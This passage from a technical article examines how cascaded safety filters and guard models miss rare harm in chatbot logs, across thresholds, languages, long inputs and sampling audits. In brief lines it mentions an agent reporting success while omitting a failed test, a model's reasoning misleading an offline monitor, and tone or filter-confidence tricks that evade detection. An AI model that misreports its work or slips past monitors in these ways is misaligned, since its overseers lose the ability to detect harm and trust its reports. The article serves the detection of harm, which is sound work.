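| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove medical text | 20% | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Balance recall and precision (highest F1) | – | 0.85 | – |
| Pick clear examples of medical text | 5% | 0.51 | 0.94 |

F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, is a poor guide for a first-stage filter, because the reviewer can correct a false alarm but cannot recover a record the filter has discarded. Many teams still choose the middle option, the threshold that maximises F1, by default. Here it would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in the corpus.

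Precision would be far below 0.45 for a rare harm. The figures in the table imply that about 9 percent of the corpus was medical, and that the threshold for recall let through about 12 percent of everything else. In the invented example, a filter with the same error rates would keep 4,950 of the 5,000 harmful conversations but also pass about 1.2 million harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.004. The reviewer would have six times as much to read as with the original filter. When harm is this rare, the share of harmless records that a filter lets through predicts the reviewer's workload far better than the filter's precision on someone else's test set.

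### How much the first stage saves

The formula given earlier can be used to compare filters before building them. If reviewing a record takes 100 units of compute, a tenfold reduction requires the first stage's compute per record plus 100 × f to be 10 or less, where f is again the fraction of harmless records that get through. The table shows what this requires of the first stages that Cunningham and colleagues tried, with the approximate compute each one uses. The reviewer here is their largest classifier, which takes as much compute to run as the chat model.

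| First stage | Cost (reviewer = 100) | Largest f for a tenfold saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running-average probe | 0.1 | 9.9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3 | 7% |
| Last layer of the chat model, retrained | 4.25 | 5.75% |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9 | 1% |
| Separate classifier, large | 25 | not possible |

The probe with an added question appends a question about whether the input is harmful and scores the activations at the end of it. The retrained layer is the chat model's final step, fine-tuned to classify, and it reuses everything the model computes before that step. Used alone, the retrained layer performed about as well as the large separate classifier with roughly a sixth of the compute. The two better probes performed between the medium classifier and a small one that uses 2 units of compute.

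Cunningham and colleagues trained the filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. They tested them on about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, about 2,500 prompts from people who had broken through an earlier model's defences, and a set of harmless prompts. They kept the strong second stage fixed and varied how many prompts each first stage passed to it. Both the probes and the retrained layer gave better results than separate small classifiers for the same amount of compute. The retrained layer generally did best, but the running-average probe did better when total compute was limited to less than 5 units, because the retrained layer uses nearly all of that before the second stage runs.

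The invented example shows how two stages can outscore the strong classifier alone, as they sometimes did in these tests. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. Working alone on all 10,000,000 conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Behind the filter, it receives only 196,000 harmless conversations and raises about 200 false alarms, if its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. A team that could tolerate 10,000 false alarms could then lower the reviewer's threshold until it flagged 5 percent of the harmless conversations it received, and it would catch more of the harmful ones too. It could still find at most the 4,000 harmful conversations that the filter passed. Adding a filter therefore finds more harmful conversations only if the extra ones the reviewer catches at the lower threshold outnumber those the filter discards.

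This was also a fixed set of prompts, written by people who were not trying to fool these filters. Cunningham and colleagues warn that anyone who learns to make the first stage confident that a prompt is safe also evades the stronger model, which never receives the prompt. People whose conversations were logged earlier could not have targeted a filter that did not exist yet, but some may have been disguising their requests from similar filters.

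### Setting a threshold to reach a target recall

A team can decide what recall it wants and then find a threshold that achieves it, rather than guessing one. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called SUPG. One of its motivating cases was a Stanford laboratory with nine months of video of flowering bushes, in which hummingbirds appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of frames. The biologists wanted to find at least 90 percent of the frames with hummingbirds but could watch only a small part of the video.

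The user specifies a target recall, an acceptable probability of falling short of that target, and the number of records the reviewer can label. The simplest version for a first-stage filter works as follows.

1. Run the filter on every record and store the scores. From here on, the filter must not change.
2. Draw a random sample from all the records, including those with low scores, and have the reviewer label it.
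3. Take the harmful records in the sample and find the highest threshold that keeps the target share of them, such as 90 out of 100.
4. Lower the threshold further, to allow for the chance that the sample was a lucky one.
5. Apply the final threshold to the whole collection. Keep any harmful records from the sample that fall below it, since the reviewer has already found them.

Step 4 matters because the threshold from step 3 will be too high about half the time. An earlier system that skipped this step, NoScope, reached a 90 percent recall target in only about half of its runs. Kang and colleagues replace the target with a stricter one,

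stricter target = U / (U + L),

where U is an upper confidence limit on how many harmful records lie above the step 3 threshold and L is a lower limit on how many lie below it. With 90 above, 10 below and a 5 percent chance of failure, this works out at 0.988, so the final threshold has to keep 99 of the 100. Their limits are cautious. An exact binomial calculation would require only 96.

When harm is rare, it is hard to find 100 harmful records. At the prevalence in the invented example, a sample would need 200,000 conversations to contain that many, which is as many as the reviewer reads in the whole search. Even if the threshold keeps every harmful record in the sample, there must be at least 29 of them to support a claim of 90 percent recall with 95 percent confidence (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05), and finding 29 takes about 58,000 labels.

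Kang and colleagues reduce this cost by sampling high-scoring records more often. They show that if the scores are accurate probabilities, sampling in proportion to the square root of the score is best. A record with a score of 0.64 is then 8 times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.01. Sampling in proportion to the score itself would make it 64 times as likely, but this is little better than sampling evenly because it relies too heavily on the filter. Weighting each labelled record by the inverse of its chance of selection removes the bias. To guard against a bad filter, they mix in 10 percent even sampling.

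The method works well when most of the harmful records score high, but it gives little protection when the filter scores some of them far too low. In a sample of 20,000 from the invented example, about 2,000 records would come from the even part. Fewer than one in five such samples would include, in that part, any of the 1,000 harmful conversations that the original filter discards. If a sample contains no low-scoring harmful records, L is zero and the threshold is set at the score of the lowest-scoring harmful record in the sample.

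### What the guarantees cover

SUPG's guarantee is exact only for very large samples. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, found cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75 percent of the time when the permitted failure rate was 10 percent. Their method, BARGAIN, uses a statistical test that holds for samples of any size. Its basic form samples uniformly, which makes the guarantee almost useless when harm is rare. They tested this form on 50,000 images, of which 0.1 percent were relevant, with 400 labels and a target recall of 90 percent. The precision was 0.1 percent, the same as with no filter, because the sample had too few relevant images to justify discarding anything.

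Zeighami and colleagues also proved that when relevant records are few, precision must be low for any method that samples high-scoring records at least as often as low-scoring ones and guarantees the target recall on every possible dataset. To avoid this, they offer a weaker guarantee. The user sets a minimum density (2 percent in their tests), and the method first looks for the range of high scores in which at least that share of records is relevant. It guarantees recall only within that range and may ignore any relevant records below it. On the same images, precision rose to 97.8 percent and the method still met its target recall.

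In the datasets tested, very few relevant records had low scores, so little was lost. But in a safety search, low-scoring harmful records are the biggest concern. In the invented example, one in 9,800 discarded conversations is harmful, a rate about 200 times lower than a 2 percent minimum. The guarantee would not apply to most of the subtle cases.

Other methods guarantee accuracy, the share of all records on which the cascade agrees with the expensive model. In a method by He and colleagues, a small model first judges a short extract, then the full document, and passes whatever is still uncertain to a large, expensive one. Relaxing the first threshold changes both the number and the mix of records that reach the second, so the method tests up to 2,048 pairs of thresholds on one random sample of the collection and picks the cheapest pair that meets the accuracy guarantee. If no pair does,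 the large model judges everything.

A guarantee of 90 percent accuracy is no use for finding rare harm. In the invented example, a filter that called every conversation harmless would be 99.95 percent accurate but have a recall of zero. He et al. state that their guarantee does not cover recall or performance on the rarer class. On one of their tests with few positive records, accuracy was 0.907, but the F1 score averaged across the two classes was 0.594.

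*Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026) also offers an accuracy guarantee. The method sets aside half of the labelled data to adjust the thresholds, so that it doesn't tune and test the chain on the same records. This made the resulting chains 1.43 times as expensive on average.

| Method | What it guarantees | Weakness when harm is rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SUPG | Recall or precision, for large samples | Can miss the target when the sample has few harmful records |
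| BARGAIN, even sampling | Recall, for any sample size | May pass nearly everything |
| BARGAIN, focused sampling | Recall where harm is dense enough | May ignore low-scoring harm |
| BARGAIN (accuracy version), Task Cascades, CascadeFilter | Accuracy | Recall can be zero |

All of these guarantees are relative to the sample's labels, which come from the expensive model in most of these experiments. If the reviewer fails to recognise some kind of harm, it labels those records harmless, and the threshold does not account for them. This has little effect on accuracy, because a reviewer that is wrong on 1 percent of records can lower true accuracy by at most one percentage point. It can affect recall much more. In the invented example, the reviewer overlooks 400 harmful conversations, which are 0.004 percent of all records but a tenth of the harmful conversations that reach it.

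### Why past finds give too strict a threshold

Harmful cases from earlier searches are a biased sample for setting the threshold, even though most teams already have them and collecting 29 harmful records at random takes a lot of work. An earlier filter passed every one of those cases, so they tend to be ones that filters catch easily.

The problem is easiest to see when the filter has not changed. In the invented example, all 3,600 confirmed cases scored above the old threshold, so a team aiming for 90 percent recall would conclude that the filter could be stricter and raise the threshold until it kept only 3,240 of them. If the confirmed cases are typical of the harm that the filter had been passing, its true recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. Recalibrating on the next batch of confirmed cases would lower it again.

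A new filter does not solve this. Suppose the team replaces the filter and tries three thresholds. The past finds are 95 percent overt and 5 percent subtle, while the true mix is 80 percent overt and 20 percent subtle.

| Invented example: threshold | Overt cases kept | Subtle cases kept | Recall on past finds | Recall on all harmful conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 95% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
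| 0.6 | 97% | 45% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 60% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The team needs a threshold of 0.4 to reach 90 percent recall, but the past finds suggest that 0.8 is enough. The allowance for chance in step 4 would not prevent this error, because it is tiny with 3,600 cases. Collecting more finds of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong threshold. The table also somewhat understates the problem. It assumes that the subtle cases in the folder are typical, but they are the ones the old filter recognised, and a new filter will probably detect them more easily than other subtle cases.

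Other convenient test sets can fail in the same way. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that a validation set does not guarantee recall and recommends choosing the threshold by sampling. The sample must also be recent. Kang and colleagues found that thresholds fixed in advance can fall badly short when the data change, and He and colleagues require a new sample for each new collection.

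Past finds are still useful for training a filter and checking it for major faults. To set the threshold, the team should use a random sample of the records it is about to search. If it cannot get enough labels for this, it can rank the records by score and pass the highest-scoring ones to its reviewer, up to the number the reviewer has time to read. This fixes the amount of review but does not guarantee any level of recall, so the team then has to estimate recall from the records it discarded.

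## Finding out which kinds of harmful case are lost

Lowering the threshold recovers some kinds of case more readily than others. In the last invented table, the lowest threshold still discarded 400 of the 1,000 subtle conversations but only 80 of the 4,000 overt ones. To recover the rest, the team needs to know what they have in common, and real conversations don't come labelled "subtle". Severity can affect which cases are lost, as it did with the Claude.ai screener, which lost mild cases more often. Language, length and who is speaking can also affect this.

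### How recall varies within one system

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The test set had 2,332 synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian. Of these, 1,179 were harmful, in six categories that included romance scams, bullying and the recruitment of money mules, who move stolen money through their own accounts. Most of the harmless cases, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, closely resembled harmful ones. Three language models wrote the cases. A fourth labelled them without seeing the intended labels, and Tuzhykov reviewed the disagreements. A harmful case counted as found if the service recommended some action, such as review by a moderator.

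| Harmful cases in SITO | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| Overt | 93.6% |
| Subtle | 88.2% |
| Single messages | 92.7% |
| Conversations | 87.7% |
| Offender's own messages | 95.1% |
| Victim describing ongoing harm | 89.9% |
| Third party reporting ongoing harm | 63.6% |
| English | 88.6% |
| Ukrainian | 92.6% |
| Ukrainian translated from English | 94.1% |
| Ukrainian mixed with Russian or English, or in Latin script (four groups) | 95.2–100% |
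| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.6% |
| Written by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% |
| Written by Qwen 3.6 Plus (28 cases) | 67.9% |

The vendor engaged the company that paid for the study and gave free access to the service, but had no editorial control.

The service's recall was about five points lower on subtle cases and about five points lower on conversations. The speaker mattered much more, since the service missed 39 of the 107 reports by third parties. In a chatbot's logs, the equivalent would be a user who describes what someone else is doing. Tuzhykov did not test the service's optional settings for such reports.

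The rows overlap, because a subtle case can also be a conversation, so a gap between two rows does not prove that the named feature caused it. The measured gap for subtlety may also be too small, because language models wrote the subtle cases when asked for something subtle and polite, and real offenders may be harder to spot.

### Harm without alarming words

Filters other than keyword lists also miss harm expressed in ordinary words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston measured this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), using public test suites in eleven languages. All three work for or advise the company behind Tuteliq Detect, but they tested only open systems. For each language they used about 140 hateful statements with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. They also used several hundred harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to object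 to it.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged, English | Hate missed, English | Hate missed, Arabic | Hate missed, Hindi in Latin script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
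| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

The keyword list caught some of the hateful English statements, largely because it contained the names of groups, such as "gay" and "black". The same words made it flag harmless statements. The toxicity classifier caught 58 percent of the hateful statements but also flagged 52 percent of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

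The last three systems are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is unsafe. They did much better in English, even though their developers built them to check requests to chatbots, not moderate hate speech. PolyGuard missed only about one hateful English statement, but it flagged most of the harmless look-alikes. That may be a good trade-off for a first-stage filter, since most ordinary traffic looks much less like hate than these look-alikes do.

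A filter can also lose harmful queries because of their tone. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which a language model wrote queries that break rules drawn from AI regulations, then restated them in a professional or official style. PolyGuard flagged 67 percent of the plain queries but only 21 percent of the restated ones. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each query, the rate fell from 94 to 72 percent. PolyGuard also flagged fewer of the harmless queries in the official style (2 percent instead of 22), so a lower threshold might recover some of the harmful queries it missed.

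Text can also present itself as harmless: Anthropic found that a model's stated reasoning had misled one of its offline monitors.

### Harm diluted in long records

A filter may recognise a harmful passage on its own but miss it in a long record. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia text and ran 13 guard models on the combined text. The models flagged an average of 76 percent of the harmful inputs when the input was 256 words long, but only 25 percent at 32,768 words. The detection rate fell by only 15 percentage points for gpt-oss-safeguard, but for WildGuard it fell from 86 percent to almost zero.

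Length alone explains a smaller part of this. When Chen, Wu and Hu filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, so that nothing diluted it, average recall fell only from 85 to 68 percent. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in six of the models. When these models made their decisions, the share of attention on the harmful passage was three to five times smaller in the longest inputs than in the shortest.

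A team that monitored only false alarms would not notice the problem, because the models' accuracy on safe inputs fell by only 1.3 points on average. Some models also stopped giving usable answers. At the longest length, nearly 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs did not follow the required format. A pipeline should send records with unusable answers to the reviewer instead of counting them as harmless.

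Scoring a record in chunks makes the harmful passage a larger share of the filter's input. With settings chosen according to length, this improved the average score of six guard models on five benchmarks by 22 percent. Chunking still misses harm that builds up over many turns. The Wikipedia test did not cover this kind of harm, because each input had a single self-contained harmful text.

### Less-resourced and mixed languages

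In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 safety systems on 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and on their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. AWS Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score of 66.5 out of 100 in Singlish and less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil. WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish and 2.3 in Tamil. Two newer models, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard, scored between 76 and 87 in all four languages.

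The low scores are more informative than the high ones. A score near zero means that a system missed almost all the unsafe texts. But about 77 percent of the texts were unsafe, so a system that flagged everything would score about 87, and a score in the eighties may mean only that a system flags most texts.

Using a more capable filter can widen the performance gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often each model scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where chance is 50 percent. The average across nine languages rose from 65 percent with the small Qwen3Guard to 81 percent with the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 55 to 59 percent, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 54 percent. The statements were clear enough for individual native speakers to classify them with a balanced accuracy of 86 percent in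 Arabic and 92 percent in Hindi.

All three guard models missed the most hate in Hindi, but they also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language. A team that compared only false alarms would conclude that the models worked best in Hindi.

Other tests found no such loss. In SITO, the service did at least as well on Ukrainian and mixed text as on English. Tuzhykov tested 238 cases in both English and Ukrainian translation. The service was right only in English for 4 of them and only in Ukrainian for 7.

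Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, rewrote English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English. They ran both versions through a multilingual classifier trained on English examples, which used two thresholds to decide whether to allow a post, flag it or send it for review. On the mixed text, the classifier allowed 1.1 percent of hateful posts, down from 4.0 percent on the English. It sent 29.7 percent of all posts for review, up from 13.8 percent, and flagged 10.4 percent of harmless posts, up from 6.9 percent. In a cascade, this filter would have higher recall on mixed text than on English, but the reviewer would have much more to read.

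The amount of training data in a language is also an unreliable predictor of how well a classifier will work in it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that classifiers did particularly badly on tweets in non-European languages, but also did worse in English than in several other European languages. A team therefore has to measure recall separately in each language it cares about, including the scripts and language mixtures that people actually type.

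### Harm that consists of something left out

An assistant may fail to warn a user about a dangerous combination of medicines, or a software agent may report success without mentioning that a test failed. These records contain no harmful text for a keyword list or an embedding search to match. Stronger models also have trouble detecting such omissions, and the clearest measurements of this come from medicine.

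*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcript. The researchers prepared pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. Eight versions of a judge then scored every note. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent.

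In practice a judge has no complete note to compare against. Without one, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3 percent of the notes that were missing a fact and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, which is little better than flagging at random. Asking explicitly about completeness, taking more votes and rewording the prompt did not make it usable.

Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. Run as separate steps, this procedure caught 24.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete notes. Run as a single prompt, it caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent.

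The eight judges ran on one model family without extended reasoning. Fox and colleagues then ran two of the designs on a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off. One of the two designs flagged about 20 percent of the notes with omissions and less than 4 percent of the complete ones. Other models may therefore do better, although the Gemini judges were also much worse at finding omissions than additions.

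A safety team can borrow the approach by filtering for situations in which the assistant should have done something. To find missing warnings about medicines, the team would set the first-stage filter to send the reviewer every conversation in which a user mentions taking two drugs together, and the reviewer would check whether the assistant gave the warning. This finds only omissions that the team can describe in advance.

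### Kinds of harm that the filter never learned

Teams often train a filter by active learning, in which the current model selects the next records for people to label and is then retrained on the larger set. The harmful examples needed to start the process usually come from a keyword search when harm is rare, so they cover only part of the harm. If another group of harmful records looks very different, the model may confidently score them as harmless and never select them for labelling, so retraining has no labels from that group to correct the error. Researchers call this the missed cluster effect, and according to *DEUCE* (2025), Schütze and colleagues first recognised it in text classification in 2006.

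Silcock and Löwe (2026) reproduced it with social media comments in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. They wanted a classifier for hate speech against any religious group. Such hate speech made up 1.34 percent of the comments. The starting set had 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 others. The model then chose 100 comments for labelling in each of ten rounds.

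| How the next comments were chosen | Recall on hate against other religions | Recall on hate against Muslims | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those the model was least sure about | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| At random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Those least like the comments already labelled | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Choosing the comments with the model's least certain predictions is a standard method, but it did worse here than choosing at random. The last method, discriminative active learning, trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks those the classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it picked, 94 concerned religions missing from the starting set.

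F1 barely reflected the difference between the last two methods. One classifier found three times as much of the missing hate as the other, but neither had an F1 score significantly below the best method's in the experiment. Precision was also poor, below 0.2 for every method.

The problem does not always occur. In a second experiment, Silcock and Löwe looked for news articles about world affairs or sport but started only with examples about world affairs. Every active learning method found at least 86 percent of the sports articles. Sport is easy to recognise once a few examples are labelled, and the classifier separated the topics well from the start. Searching for a rare, loosely defined harm is probably more like the hate speech experiment, but two datasets are not enough to tell when the problem will occur.

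A cascade can produce the same loop without active learning. If a team retrains its filter on the reviewer's labels, every new training example is a record that the old filter passed. In the invented example, the new filter would train on at most 3,800 overt conversations and 200 subtle ones.

A ready-made filter can also lack a whole category. On the plain rule-breaking queries from Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service had 1 percent recall and Llama Guard 3 8B had 34 percent, compared with 94 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard. Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the rule in question, so the comparison between models is not fair. Some of the rules concern obligations that general safety categories do not include, and a filter cannot be expected to enforce those rules unless it is given them.

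### Testing for kinds of harm already on the list

The simplest test is to measure the filter's recall separately for each language, length, speaker and category that matters to the search. The team needs labelled harmful cases of every type, and these should come from a source other than the filter. It should also record how often the filter flags similar harmless cases, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall.

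Comparing the scores of harmful and harmless cases can show whether a new threshold would help. In SITO's English gambling cases, the service gave every harmful case a higher risk score than every harmless one, but it missed 14.4 percent of the harmful cases because of how it turned scores into recommendations. A lower threshold would have caught them. A single threshold can also work better in some languages than in others. The toxicity classifier in Sabadin and colleagues' tests typically gave harmless statements a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for every language, it missed 54 percent of the hate in French and 25 percent in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would even out the miss rates but would not help the classifier tell hate from harmless text, which it could hardly do in either language.

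Recall estimates based on few cases are unreliable. SITO's lowest recall was 58.8 percent, for "love bombing", in which a scammer overwhelms someone with affection. But its lowest-scoring subtypes had only 21 to 37 cases each. If a filter catches 20 of 30 cases, its true recall could plausibly be from 49 to 81 percent.

When a team compares many groups, the worst result will look bad partly by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the gap between the best and worst results averaged 9.2 percentage points. They calculated that about 200 cases per language give an 80 percent chance of detecting one language that is truly 10 points worse. Near-copies of the same sentence add less information than separate examples, so a team needs more cases if many are near-copies.

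Most teams don't have 200 real cases of every type, so they write some and plant them among the real records. Planted cases help teams compare filters and notice when an update makes a filter worse. They also test the whole path from the record list to the reviewer. The team has to mark them so that nobody counts them as real harm.

Recall on planted cases can differ greatly from recall on real ones. SITO's results varied by author, with the service finding 93.6 percent of the harmful cases written by Claude but only 19 of the 28 written by Qwen. All the Qwen cases were in English, but language does not explain the gap, since recall on the other English cases was about 89 percent. The sample is small, and Qwen may write in a way that makes harm harder for the service to detect. Either way, a team that used only Claude would have rated the filter higher than a team that used only Qwen. For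 the same reason, the choice of author can distort a benchmark's ranking of filters. Using several models to write the cases helps, and so does including cases written by people, which Tuzhykov planned to do but ran out of time to collect them.

Writing the cases can itself introduce selection bias. Fox and colleagues tried to remove all trace of a fact from 126 notes, but a panel of models accepted only 71 of the results. Many of the others still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. The accepted cases therefore lean towards facts that are easy to remove cleanly. When they moved to real notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds they had set on the planted errors carried over.

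Harmless test cases need checking too. In SITO's first draft, Gemini generated 71 variants of harmful messages meant to omit the harmful part, but the model that checked the labels classified 38 as still harmful.

### Looking for kinds that nobody has listed

Tables and planted cases test only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. The team has to look at discarded records to find other kinds.

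One way to choose which discarded records to read is to run a different filter on them and read the ones it flags. In the invented example, suppose the second filter flags 100,000 of the 9,800,000 discarded conversations, including 300 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the reviewer reads 2,000 of the flagged conversations at random, about six will be harmful. Reading 2,000 at random from all the discarded conversations would turn up a harmful one only about one time in five. Both filters miss the other 700 harmful conversations, so this method will never find them.

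The second filter should therefore fail on different cases from the first, even if it is worse overall. The two Qwen3Guard models and the version of PolyGuard that Sabadin and colleagues tested, which also builds on a Qwen model, all performed close to chance on Hindi in Latin script, so combining any two of them would help little there. The older toxicity classifier was almost useless in English but missed only 18.6 percent of the hate in Hindi. It would be a better second filter for Hindi, though it would also send the reviewer many false alarms.

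The two filters can also be the same model applied to two versions of a record, such as the original and a translation. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues sent a post for review whenever the model's decisions on the two versions differed, which reduced automatic errors but increased the amount of review. Their second version was the original English post. A team searching real logs would not have one, so its results would depend on the quality of its translations.

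Reviewing cases where two methods disagree can also quickly show which one is wrong. Fox and colleagues gave a physician ten notes on which their fact-by-fact check and the best ordinary judge had reached opposite conclusions. The physician, who did not know which method had reached which conclusion, sided with the fact-by-fact check every time. Ten notes were enough to settle that comparison, but reviewing only disagreements cannot uncover errors that both methods make.

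Reviewers can also read the discarded records that least resemble any labelled record, as in discriminative active learning. This can work even if a second filter would not recognise the harm, but only if the harm looks unusual, and most unusual records in a large log will be harmless. Hate speech made up 1.34 percent of the comments in Silcock and Löwe's experiment, while only about 0.01 percent of the discarded conversations in the invented example are harmful.

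Clustering groups similar discarded records so that people can examine each group. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, was an early example of this approach, applied to chat logs in general. It uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and names each group, so analysts can see patterns they did not think to search for.

Clustering may not help a reviewer find the first harmful conversation, but it makes similar ones easier to find afterwards. Suppose the team sorts its 9,800,000 discarded conversations into 1,000 equal groups, and all 800 subtle harmful ones land in the same group. Reading 20 conversations from every group would turn up one or two of them, the same as reading 20,000 at random. But about one in 12 conversations in that group is harmful, so once the reviewer has found one, the others are easy to collect. A good group name could also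 reveal the pattern before anyone reads a full conversation.

However, grouping by topic will separate conversations about work, health and relationships even if the same harm occurs in all of them. Grouping by summaries of how the assistant treated the user may bring those conversations together. But summarizing is another filter, because a model that overlooks the harm will leave it out of the summary.

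Disagreement sampling, reviewing unusual records and clustering can all reveal a kind of harm the team had not listed, if the reader recognises it as harm. The team can then add it to the table, write test cases for it and search the discarded records for more examples. It cannot calculate recall from the number of harmful records it finds this way, because it chose where to look.

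## Estimating recall by sampling the discarded records

The team can estimate recall by drawing discarded records at random, with known probabilities, and labelling every record drawn, whatever its filter score. These records make up an audit sample.

### The elusion test

The simplest audit gives every discarded record the same chance of selection. The team draws n of them, counts the harmful ones, x, and calculates

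elusion rate = x / n,

missed cases = number of discarded records × x / n,

filter recall = cases passed / (cases passed + missed cases).

Lawyers who search large document collections call sampling the discarded records an elusion test. The arithmetic is the same as in Begg and Greenes's correction, except that the team now has labels from the discarded group, which previously had none.

In the invented example, the team labels a random sample of 10,000 of the 9,800,000 discarded conversations. If all its labels are correct, it also knows that the filter passed 4,000 harmful conversations. Each harmful conversation in the sample adds 980 to the estimated number of harmful conversations discarded. The filter actually discarded 1,000, so the sample will contain about one on average, and the recall estimate will depend heavily on how many it happens to include.

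| Harmful conversations in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Lowest plausible recall (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.58 | 0.34 |

More than a third of the time, the sample contains nothing harmful and the formula gives a recall of 1.00. The team can then use the rule of three to estimate how high the elusion rate could still be. If a share p of the discarded records is harmful, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 labels, the elusion rate could therefore be as high as 0.03 percent, which would mean 2,940 missed conversations and a recall of 4,000 / 6,940, or 0.58. A team that reports a recall of 1.00 should also report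 this lower figure.

The rule limits how common missed cases are, but not the share of harm that a system misses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applied it to a random 600 of 20,000 conversations with a mental health AI. Clinicians who did not know the automated checks' decisions looked for users who mentioned suicide or self-harm but got no crisis resources from either the safety classifier or the model. The upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5 percent, which is 100 of the 20,000 conversations. A hundred failures would be a small share of cases if thousands of users had mentioned suicide or self-harm, but most cases if only 150 had.

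A grader who overlooks some cases needs a larger sample. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, wanted to show that fewer than 5 percent of a benchmark's transcripts had a given flaw. By the rule of three, a perfect grader would need to find no flaws in 60 transcripts (3/60 is 5 percent). The team required about 75 transcripts for a person who recognises 80 percent of flaws (60/0.8) and about 120 for an AI scanner that recognises half (60/0.5).

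### What went wrong with elusion tests in court cases

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software often discards most of the collection before anyone reads it. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that some early legal teams decided when to stop reviewing by sampling the discarded documents to estimate elusion, the fraction of them that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, which the paper says led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399".

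A margin of error of two percentage points is small for a share near one half but very large for a rare class. In the invented example, 2 percent of the discarded conversations is 196,000, nearly 200 times the number of harmful ones among them. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the margin of error on recall is several times larger than the advertised margin. It argues that a sample of 385 or 2,400 may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

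A 2023 ruling published by FindLaw, in a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, describes a test of this size. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its search had left out and found two that it should have handed over. At that rate, the search missed about 493 documents in total, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to about 1,800.

A target for the elusion rate alone can also be far too lenient. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 screened a collection of health conversations for ones about mental health, and three clinicians reviewed those it selected. The clinicians also reviewed 150 conversations that the model had rejected, without knowing which ones these were. This is a good precaution, because reviewers who know they are seeing only rejected records may expect to find nothing. If the clinicians wanted to include more than 5 percent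 of these 150, a second model searched the remaining rejects and the clinicians reviewed what it found.

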